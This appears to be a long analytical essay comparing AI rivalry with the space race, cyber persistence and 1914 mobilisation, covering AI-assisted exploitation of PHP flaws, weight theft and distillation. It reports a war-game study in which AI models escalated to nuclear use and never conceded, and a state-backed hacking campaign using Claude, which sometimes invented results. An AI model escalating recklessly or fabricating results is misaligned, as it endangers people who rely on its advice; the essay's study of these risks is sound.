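The Moon landing was an achievement everyone could recognize, but there is no agreed definition of winning in AI, and politicians can claim with each new model that their country has fallen behind. A race for prestige in AI could therefore last much longer than Apollo did.

AI is also funded differently from Apollo, which depended on Congress and could be cut once America had won. Private companies pay for most American AI, and they expect to earn the money back from customers because models have practical uses that a Moon landing did not. They would keep building even if the government had no interest in competing with other countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one view that the actual race is mostly between American companies.

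China may not be racing for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest that it is, but warns that China might feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Eisenhower had the same worry about space, and the government told its officials to play down talk of a race.

Losing a race in AI would matter more than losing the race to the Moon. The Soviet Union didn't become any easier to attack when it lost. A country that fell far behind in AI might be poorer and weaker in war, so a government can't dismiss the contest as merely about prestige.

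### Which AI milestones bring prestige

Barnhart noted in 2022 that major AI breakthroughs had often been hard for non-experts to see or understand. Some later ones fit her requirements better:

| Milestone | Exclusive | Visible | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's matches | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a champion lost |
| DeepSeek's R1 | No | Yes | Yes, because it was good and cheap |
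| A benchmark record | For a few weeks or months | Mostly within the industry | Hardly |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Its fame is, its content isn't |

Benchmark records are a poor source of prestige because they are hard for the public to grasp and remember. Kennedy complained that people kept telling him America led the world because of an expensive scientific instrument at Stanford, and that he couldn't remember what the instrument, a particle accelerator, was. A score of 97 percent on a mathematics test has the same problem, although a newspaper can simplify it by reporting who is ahead. Developers can also choose tests that make their models look good, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro.

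A famous proof works much better. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Few people could state it, but many knew it was the most famous problem in mathematics, and nobody else can be first to prove it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this result for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

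The credit went more to a company than to a country. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, so investors were watching as well as governments. The Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak called the result "a victory for humans making machines" in Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026). He worried that companies would decide what counts as a theorem because only they have the machines, and he didn't mention how America ranked. A government could still claim the next such success for the nation, particularly if a Chinese model achieved it first.

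### A national programme

The usual recommendation is to respond as America did to Sputnik, with a national effort to regain the lead. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, calls an AI model trained in China today's equivalent of Sputnik and discusses how Trump can win the race. The argument for such an effort requires that the rival's success reveals a real gap, that the gap matters, and that government money is what's missing.

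The missile gap shows that the first premise can be wrong, so governments should test a foreign model and publish the results before they fund a response to it. Eisenhower had to keep his best evidence secret, but a tester such as CAISI can download an open-weight model and announce within weeks how far it is behind leading American models. This won't settle the matter if China has better unreleased models.

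The premise about money is the weakest. Nobody would have sent people to the Moon in the 1960s without a government to pay for it, but American companies already spend far more on AI than Apollo cost. A government crash programme would mostly duplicate their work. Some of the less glamorous responses to Sputnik are better models. In 1958 Congress paid for student loans and science teaching, and the Pentagon set up the research agency that later funded Licklider's work on computing. Both built the broad base of skills that Ding thinks matters most.

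### A harmless goal

The other recommendation is to redirect the rivalry toward a safer goal. Barnhart suggests that governments have more freedom to choose their projects when they compete for prestige than when they compete for security, and that they could win admiration by using AI to solve social problems. The CIA once proposed an "International Medical Year" to fight diseases such as malaria as an alternative to competing in space. China and America could compete to end a disease using AI, and both would benefit whichever country won.

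The space race gives this idea only modest support, because the superpowers kept building missiles while they built Moon rockets. Harmless goals are also harder to find in AI. The Saturn rocket was useless as a missile, but the AI methods behind a celebrated mathematical proof may be useful for much else. Yudkowsky argues that these methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. A contest to cure a disease would be safer if it rewarded curing the most patients with existing models rather than training the most powerful new model.

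The 1967 treaty may be easier to copy than the joint Moon mission. Without settling who is ahead, Washington and Beijing could agree in advance on limits to what either would do with a lead in AI, such as not interfering with the other's control of its nuclear weapons. Such a promise would be harder to trust than one about the Moon, where a military base would have been difficult to hide. But it would address each side's fear of what the other would do with a lead, which makes losing intolerable, and both governments have more reason to sign while each thinks the other might win.

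## Cyber operations and rivalry without a decisive blow

States have been breaking into each other's computers for more than three decades without starting a war so far, and without the clear winner that the race to the Moon had. Some American strategists think cyber rivalry is by nature constant, below the level of war and decided by the build-up of small gains. If rivalry in AI works the same way, governments should prepare for a long contest in which leads are temporary.

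### The attack that never came

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which hackers could derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid. Analysts had been predicting wars decided by information since the 1990s. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) compares these forecasts with what Douhet expected of bombers. Bombers did destroy cities in the Second World War, but nobody has yet shown that hacking can do comparable damage. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) criticises exaggerated claims based on few observations, a mistake the Air Staff also made.

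*Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues instead that networks connect rival states all the time, whereas armies meet only when one of them moves. Lawfare calls this "constant contact". Software also keeps changing, so new flaws appear as engineers fix old ones. A state that waits for attacks will always be behind, so every state has a reason to keep looking for openings in its rivals' networks and closing its own. No single operation has to matter much, because small gains can add up. In The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, the three argue that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have spent years accumulating such gains at America's expense.

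States also have a reason to keep their cyber attacks small, because a large one could lead the target to respond with bombs. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, the threat of such a response seems to prevent the largest cyber attacks but fails to stop smaller ones. War on the Rocks attributes this failure to the threatened punishment being out of proportion to the harm, and few governments would believe a threat to bomb them over stolen files.

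In 2018 the United States adopted a policy along these lines, called persistent engagement, under which its hackers confront rivals inside foreign networks without waiting for an attack at home. Goldman was a strategist at US Cyber Command, which carries out the policy, so the theory isn't a detached assessment of it. Lowy Institute's *Binary error* suggests that the book may underestimate the risk of escalation. A state losing badly through small steps might decide to take a large one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that whether hacking calms or inflames a crisis depends on geopolitical conditions, so a record of little escalation in calm years is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

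### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains why no "cyber Pearl Harbor" has happened by comparing hackers to spies. Both secretly get into a system someone else built and turn it against its owner. If the victim notices, it can delete the malicious software and repair the flaw, which usually ends the operation.

Attackers must stay hidden, so they have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces an effect. Intensity is how badly the attack hurts each target and how many targets it hits. Control is how well the attacker can direct the system and what happens there. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes. One that breaks into more systems gives more victims a chance to notice. Careful preparation reduces both risks but takes months or years. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at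 most two of speed, intensity and control.

Russian hackers spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies before they cut off about 225,000 customers in December 2015, but engineers restored power within hours. NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage, about $10 billion worldwide, but its makers lost control of it and it hit companies in Russia too. Even Stuxnet, a carefully prepared program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spread well beyond its target, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010.

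Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of what hacking can achieve ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that every operation based on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, so hacking becomes less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent and important. His reply is convincing for sabotage in a crisis, but less so for peacetime spying, which his study left out and in which hackers are seldom in a hurry.

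### Twenty years of incidents

Researchers have tested these ideas with the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which lists publicly known cyber operations between rival states. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes the version covering 2000 to 2020. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used earlier data to see how often victims retaliated.

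| Finding | Number | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 61% of 433 incidents | 2000–2020 |
| Simple disruption | 28% of 433 | 2000–2020 |
| Damage to the target's systems | 10.7% of 433 | 2000–2020 |
| Won a concession | 2.8% of 433 | 2000–2020 |
| Met cyber retaliation within a year | 89 of 272 operations | 2000–2016 |
| Met retaliation above a low level | 35 of 272 | 2000–2016 |

The researchers also scored each incident's severity from 1 to 10, where 10 means mass death, and none scored above 6. Retaliation was usually no more severe than the original attack. Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were American counterattacks against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Sometimes hacking took the place of something worse. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, a wave of cyberattacks targeted Turkish banks and government websites, but Russia didn't bomb Turkish bases.

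Concessions look even rarer when two versions of the dataset are compared. The earlier version had 266 incidents, of which 4.5 percent, or about 12, won a concession. In the larger version, 2.8 percent of 433 incidents is also about 12, so the researchers had added 167 incidents and apparently no further concessions. In Valeriano and Jensen's data, every operation that won a concession was also backed by diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

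The dataset can't include undiscovered operations, and it leaves out operations by criminals. Many of the rivals also had nuclear weapons or powerful allies, which gave them other reasons to avoid war. The figures are still good evidence against the forecast of a cyber Pearl Harbor, since an attack on that scale would have been hard to hide.

Data on whether victims make concessions are weaker evidence about whether hacking benefits the attacker, because a spy doesn't need the victim to concede anything. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personal records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. That theft would count as a failure if judged by concessions, but as a large gain under persistence theory.

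### Hackers and soldiers in Ukraine

Hacking might still matter in war by helping an army or frightening its opponents. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, tested this on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks from August 2013 to February 2016 and 26,289 violent events from February 2014 onwards, and kept only events that more than one source had reported. Their main analysis covers the nine months of heaviest fighting, from May 2014 to February 2015. They used a standard model for series that may influence one another:

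Yₜ = B₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + BₚYₜ₋ₚ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + εₜ

Yₜ contains four numbers for day t: violent attacks by the government side, violent attacks by the rebels, and cyber attacks by each side's hackers. The B terms measure how well the numbers from earlier days predict those for day t. X accounts for elections, ceasefires and holidays. The μ terms are a constant and a trend, and ε is whatever is left over. If hacking forced an enemy to hold back, violence should fall in the days after a burst of cyber attacks.

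Kostyuk and Zhukov found no clear link in either direction between hacking and fighting, and the two sides' hackers didn't seem to respond to each other. Violence on the ground, by contrast, clearly provoked more violence. The rebels responded to government attacks at once, while the government's response to rebel attacks peaked after about two days.

Most of these attacks were minor, such as flooding websites with traffic. Kostyuk and Zhukov also had to use daily totals for the whole country because they couldn't locate the cyber attacks, so they would have missed a hack that helped one unit on one day. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was a harder test because a major cyber power was fighting for high stakes. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper from that December, Russian cyber attacks may have helped modestly at the start but had done negligible damage since.

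### Stolen and imitated models

*Cyber Persistence Theory* is about computer networks, so an argument about AI has to adapt its premises:

1. The effects of an attack are reversible and fade.
2. Defenders learn from each attack and adapt.
3. So leads are temporary, and the right policy is steady contest and resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a loss and recover.

Rival states compete over AI models partly by stealing weights and partly by distillation. The first premise fits theft badly, because an AI developer can't retrieve stolen weights the way a power company can restore electricity after an attack. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers, and Meta could not recall the copies.

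A stolen model also loses value as better ones replace it. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so a government that steals a model on its release day gains only about four months over one that waits and downloads an equivalent. That is still long enough to matter in hacking. A government that stole every new model would also stay close to the frontier for as long as its thefts kept succeeding, while its rival paid for the research.

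Public cases of stolen frontier model weights are hard to find, though a careful thief would leave few signs. Theft of know-how is better documented. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI computers.

Distillation fits persistence theory much better. A single question to a chatbot is harmless, and no government would retaliate over one, but enough answers can help train a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in 2026, describing thousands of fraudulent accounts. A company can close such accounts to stop further copying, but its rivals can open more, and closing them doesn't remove what the other model has already learned.

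The second premise holds up fairly well here. Developers can look for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions and warn each other about them. If Chinese models fall further behind, as Ahmed warned they might, the crackdown on distillation may be part of the reason, though export controls would be too.

The resulting policy is to make copying slow and expensive, while assuming that rivals will have something similar within months. Under this policy, AI developers would give fewer employees and computers access to model weights. Everyone else would repair their software before a rival gets the model that can break into it. Project Glasswing was created for such repairs.

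### Mythos and the PHP flaws

Two events in 2026 tested whether defenders can still adapt when AI does much of the hacking. The first was the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two things an attacker has to do, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want.

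Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even a three-month lead is a jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

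The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a large improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every attempt. But Quinn reports that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could seriously threaten a well-defended system. The tests are therefore good evidence that the model is more skilled, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against defenders who fight back.

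The second event involved real defenders. About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but didn't think anyone could exploit them, so the bugs stayed unfixed (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October because details had leaked before the planned announcement.

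Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, days before patches were available, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, which also reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. This activity seems to have consisted of attempts rather than successful break-ins. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Sanabria, a security specialist, had also seen no evidence of breaches by then.

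Later accounts disagree. In early November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline saying that an exploit "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The October reports are a firmer basis for judging the first week, and they describe a disaster that defenders mostly avoided.

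Rapid patching was only part of the reason. Sanabria thought none of the public exploits worked, because the flaws were very hard to use. Calif and another security company, Trail of Bits, had working versions but kept them private. If an intelligence service had built the exploit first, it would have told nobody, and there would have been no fix to install. The contest continued after the emergency, and in late November Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route.

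### Whether skilled labour was the limit

Cyber attacks may have been indecisive because secret access is always fragile, or because few people had the skills to carry out many attacks at once. AI would change much more if the cause was a shortage of skilled people.

The 2022 invasion supports the first explanation, since Russia had many experienced hackers and still achieved little. Victims could restore their systems, and Gavin adds in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that hacking can't occupy a country. The PHP flaws support the second explanation. They sat unfixed for two years because nobody had put in the work to exploit them, and AI reduced the work required. People may have dismissed many other bugs for the same reason. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Only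 a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results.

War on the Rocks offers a third explanation for why American operations were slow. Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, so operations took weeks or months even when the technology allowed faster ones. AI wouldn't remove that delay unless commanders also changed how they approve attacks.

The number of systems an attacker can hold at once depends heavily on labour. It is roughly the number the attacker breaks into each month multiplied by the number of months it goes undetected in each. A team that breaks into two a month and keeps each for five months holds about ten. If AI lets the same team break into 20 a month, it holds about 100. Defenders would have to find intruders in two weeks instead of five months to bring the total back to ten. With 100 systems ready, the team could attempt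 something closer to Panetta's forecast.

Maschmeyer's trade-off would still exist, but all three limits could loosen. A hacker who finishes a year's work in a week can use some of the saved time to improve control or attack more targets. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would also become easier. Defenders can use the same models to find intruders and write patches, but they have to get the patches installed. Arghire noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and Sanabria pointed out that old routers and storage devices also use PHP. The owners of these devices may never update them.

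### Signs that the comparison has failed

The clearest sign of a break from the record since 2000 would be lasting damage. A six-hour blackout fits that record, but a six-week blackout caused by hackers destroying equipment that takes months to replace would not. A government giving up territory or dropping an ally because of hacking alone would also be a break.

A fast, widespread and well-controlled attack would be evidence against Maschmeyer's argument even if it did little harm. For example, hackers might enter hundreds of well-defended networks within days of a crisis starting and disable only the ones they had chosen.

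Defenders could also track how long it takes to turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit. If that time falls to hours while most organisations still need weeks to install a fix, most of them will adapt too late. Epoch AI expects that wide access to abilities like Mythos's would require much faster patching.

The comparison holds for AI only if rivals keep catching up. It would fail if the leader's models sped up its own research so much that its lead grew with each generation despite theft and distillation. A policy of steady contest would then leave the followers further behind each year.

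## Railways in 1914 and pressure to act first

In the summer of 1914, Europe's great powers went from an assassination to a general war in just over five weeks. A popular explanation is that railways pushed them into it, because armies that moved by train seemed to gain an advantage by mobilizing first and could not easily stop once they had started. If this explanation is right, AI could make the next crisis harder to control, because armed forces want it partly for its speed.

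### How an army moved by train

When a European power mobilised, it called up its reservists, equipped them and took them by train to the frontier. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* describes the German army's plan. For the first few days, trains took reservists to their units. Civilian traffic stopped on the third day. From the evening of the fifth day to the fourteenth, trains carried whole formations to the frontier. An army corps filled about 140 trains and usually got 20 a day, so it needed a week to assemble. The trains averaged only 30 kilometres an hour, which left some slack for breakdowns, according to *Railroads Mobilization-4*. By mid-August more than two million men had arrived in the west.

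A few days mattered because Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, which were allies. Its generals planned to send most of the army through Belgium and beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces. Russia was slow partly because its railways were poor. *Railways (Russian Empire)* (Cvetkovski, 2014) attributes their condition to the country's size, its underdeveloped industry and inconsistent policy. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to keep more troops in the east and might not have enough to defeat France. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège by the fourth day of mobilisation, because two armies had to pass through the town. Germany therefore had to attack a neutral country almost as soon as it mobilised, while the other powers could mobilise and wait.

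Russia could mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, which might reassure Germany, or order a general mobilisation. Its generals objected to partial mobilisation because they had no proper plan for it and because it would disrupt the railways they would need for a general mobilisation later.

| Date, 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of the Austrian heir |
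| 24–25 July | Russia decides to start secret preparations for mobilisation |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary |
| 30 July | Germany presses Austria-Hungary to negotiate; Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
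| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

### War by timetable

The best-known version of the railway argument comes from Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, which describes the war as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". The argument goes like this:

1. The side that mobilises first gains a large advantage, so nobody can afford to wait.
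2. Staff officers have fixed the plans in advance, and nobody can change them once the trains are running.
3. So each mobilisation forces the next one, and leaders lose control.

The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* suggests a weaker version, in which Europe's conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were a catalyst.

Moving first probably helped less than most generals supposed. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. A defender can bring up reserves on its own trains, as France did before stopping the Germans on the Marne in September 1914.

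Some German officers also had doubts. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg cites pre-war German staff studies which concluded that the army couldn't surround and destroy the French. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had predicted a "long and tedious struggle". But Germany had no other plan ready, so its generals still feared losing a day.

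Trachtenberg also rejects the idea that leaders lost control. Russian ministers knew that their preparations of 24 and 25 July might provoke Germany, so they tried to keep them secret. On 30 July the French advised Russia to claim that it was slowing down while carrying on. German intelligence had already noticed the preparations. In a memorandum of 29 July, *Intervention der Armee anlässlich der Julikrise*, Moltke warned the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany's military position was getting worse every day.

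Bethmann had thought Russia was bluffing. After he learned of its partial mobilisation, he sent a telegram to Vienna at three in the morning on 30 July, refusing to let Austria-Hungary drag Germany into "a world conflagration". Britain's warning that it would probably fight may have influenced him as much. Either way, he started looking for a settlement only when he saw the danger was real. Russia's general mobilisation later that day left him almost no time to find one.

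Two of Trachtenberg's critics, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, blame Germany much more than he does. Copeland thinks that German leaders preferred a continental war to a settlement. Their dispute with Trachtenberg is about who chose war, so it doesn't support Taylor. Gavin also denies that railways caused the war. He blames political rivalries, such as France's wish to recover Alsace-Lorraine and Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbian nationalism, though he thinks that hopes of a short war made governments more willing to risk one.

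### Whether the German army could have turned east

Taylor's best evidence is a conversation in Berlin on 1 August. Soon after Germany ordered mobilisation, a telegram arrived from its ambassador in London saying that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany fought only Russia. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke refused. In the version that Chicago Boyz (2018) reproduces, he said that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" because the arrangements had taken a year, and he warned that the result would be an "unorganized mass of armed men" without proper supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, would have given a different answer.

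Hermann von Staab, the General Staff's railway chief, heard about this only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. According to Weapons and Warfare, in 1925 he published a book of tables and charts showing how Germany could have transferred four armies to the east. Tsouras (2013) gives Staab's figures as a million men in ten days.

Staab was defending his reputation, and he had years to work out on paper what Moltke would have had to start that night. The move would also have stripped the western frontier of troops just as France was mobilising. Still, Staab's tables suggest that the trains weren't the obstacle. Moltke was probably right that he couldn't switch that evening, but this was because his own staff had dropped its alternative plan for the east in 1913 to concentrate on the west.

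Leaders could also still halt military moves at the last moment. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that night after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. On 1 August the Kaiser halted a division that was about to enter Luxembourg, although a few soldiers had already crossed the border. The offer from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and late that night he let Moltke go ahead.

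### Fear of next week and fear of 1917

Japan's war in 1941 was preventive. German generals in 1914 also had a preventive motive, because they feared that Russia's new railways would help end Germany's advantage within a few years. They had a pre-emptive motive as well, because they feared that Russia would get its troops into position first.

*Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) recounts that Russia and France agreed on a programme of new railways in December 1913. By 1917–18 it would let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the frontier up to 30 percent faster. If that movement had taken six weeks, the new lines would have saved nearly ten days, and Germany's plan did not allow for losing that much time. On 7 July 1914, with the crisis under way, the Russian parliament gave final approval to a large expansion of the army.

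Germany would have found it hard to keep up. It had paid for its own last expansion with a one-off wealth tax that needed Socialist votes. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", because the army had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in a war in 1914, but not two years later.

Stevenson thinks the arms race is necessary but not sufficient to explain the war, and that it mattered most for the timing. He finds the same danger in 1870, when the elder Moltke thought it better to fight France before it could modernise its army. But a similar race between 1887 and 1893 ended in a fairly stable balance, with both sides better armed. A shrinking military advantage therefore doesn't always lead to war. Schuker adds that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its forces.

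The two fears also reinforced each other. A rival's war preparations during a crisis look like proof that it will be just as hostile later, when it is stronger. Trachtenberg uses this to explain why the same Russian measures pushed Bethmann towards both negotiation and war.

### Faster weapons and shorter menus

Gavin applies the railway case to cyber weapons, which also leave leaders less time to decide. The argument extends easily to AI. If software can find targets and plan strikes within minutes, the side that acts first may destroy the other side's weapons or communications before the other side can respond. A government that fears this will let software make more of the decisions. Its leaders may then learn of a clash only after it has grown into a battle.

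Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this danger to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. American warships already have defences that can shoot down missiles automatically, because people can't react fast enough. Scharre expects such automation to spread along whole fronts over several decades. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate as suddenly as trading algorithms have sometimes crashed the stock market. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices swing too far, but armies have no equivalent.

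AI that only advises people carries a less obvious risk. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that an algorithm may give commanders a list of options that leaves out more creative ones, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. The Kaiser had a similar problem in 1914, when Moltke offered him only one plan.

Some governments may even want rivals to believe that software is in charge. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that automated its threats for this reason would give up the chance to change its mind.

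AI could also create a closing window. Germany in 1914 could mobilize faster than Russia but feared that Russia would catch up, so its position was closer to that of the United States in AI than to China's. An American government that expected to lose its lead might want to use it while it lasted. But a lead of a few months leaves little time to gain anything, and a better model doesn't neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. The temptation would be much stronger if AI seemed able to do so, for example by locating missile submarines.

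### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and told only that player.

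At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
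|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games) |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in its one case. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

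The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to 1914. GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models, but with a deadline it won six out of eight. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline.

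In every game about a shift in power, the models also produced arguments for acting before the balance changed. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so these arguments are mostly evidence that the models were responding to the instructions, not that they arrived at the idea independently.

The games are weak evidence about how states would behave, because no people played and the models had no voters to answer to and no real cities to lose. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in any of the many crises since 1945. The games are more useful as a test of AI advisers. An armed service that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it restrained, but might have got very different advice in a crisis with an ultimatum about to expire. Developers have since released stronger models, which need the same tests.

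Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by the scenario's wording. This suggests that the aggression doesn't come only from the design of Payne's game. But comparing people with models can't show what happens when a person decides with a model's advice. Researchers could test that by giving several teams of officials the same crisis, letting only some of them consult a model, and seeing which teams escalated.

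### Buying time

The usual advice drawn from 1914 is to keep options reversible, slow decisions down and agree in advance on how to talk during a crisis.

A reversible option is useful only if someone has prepared it. If the General Staff had kept its eastern plan up to date, the Kaiser would have had a real choice on 1 August. The equivalent for AI would be software that a commander can halt partway through an operation, with a rehearsed plan for what forces do next. Kimball proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

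The events of 30 July provide the strongest case for slowing down. About half a day separated Bethmann's telegram to Vienna from the tsar's order for general mobilisation, and a few more days might have been enough to find out whether a settlement was possible. Kimball wants nuclear powers to commit to human control over any use of nuclear weapons and to move away from plans for immediate retaliation. A country can do some of this alone. For example, if its submarines can survive an attack, it doesn't have to fire within minutes of a warning.

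A crisis can be made too safe, though. Bethmann changed course because he was frightened, and a rival that faces no danger has little reason to compromise. Governments would do better to lengthen the time between a threat and the first shot than to make threats harmless.

Gavin is struck by how few institutions Europe had for handling a crisis. Rivals had no regular place to meet, allies hardly shared their plans, and generals kept their own plans from ministers. Bethmann learned only at the last minute how far the attack on Liège would limit his diplomacy. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 may help rivals communicate, but it won't help a minister who doesn't know what the country's own software will do once somebody turns it on.

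None of these measures would have removed Germany's fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917. That would have required limits on the armies and railways, or some reason to believe that a stronger Russia would leave Germany alone.

### Timetables and software

Moltke's staff needed about a year to prepare a deployment. AI planning software might draft an alternative in minutes and check whether there were enough trains or aircraft to carry it out, so the claim that nobody can change the plan is much weaker for AI than it was for railways. People can also pause software in seconds, but a commander may not dare to while the enemy's software is still running, and nobody can recall a missile. Railways gave diplomats more time. A German corps took a week to assemble at the frontier after the order to mobilise, whereas automated weapons might leave only minutes.

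Railways were also easy to see. As Gavin notes, a spy could count the tracks leading to a border, and everyone could tell when an army had taken over the trains. Software can't be observed this way. Scharre adds that countries can compare their tanks and aircraft but can't easily tell whose drone software is better. Both sides might therefore expect to win, which makes a war more likely.

AI could still give leaders better information. In July 1914 Bethmann had to guess whether Russia was bluffing. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence could see its preparations very well, partly through satellite images, and warned America's allies. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI might make it harder still to gather forces in secret, which would reduce the fear of a surprise attack and therefore the pressure to strike first.

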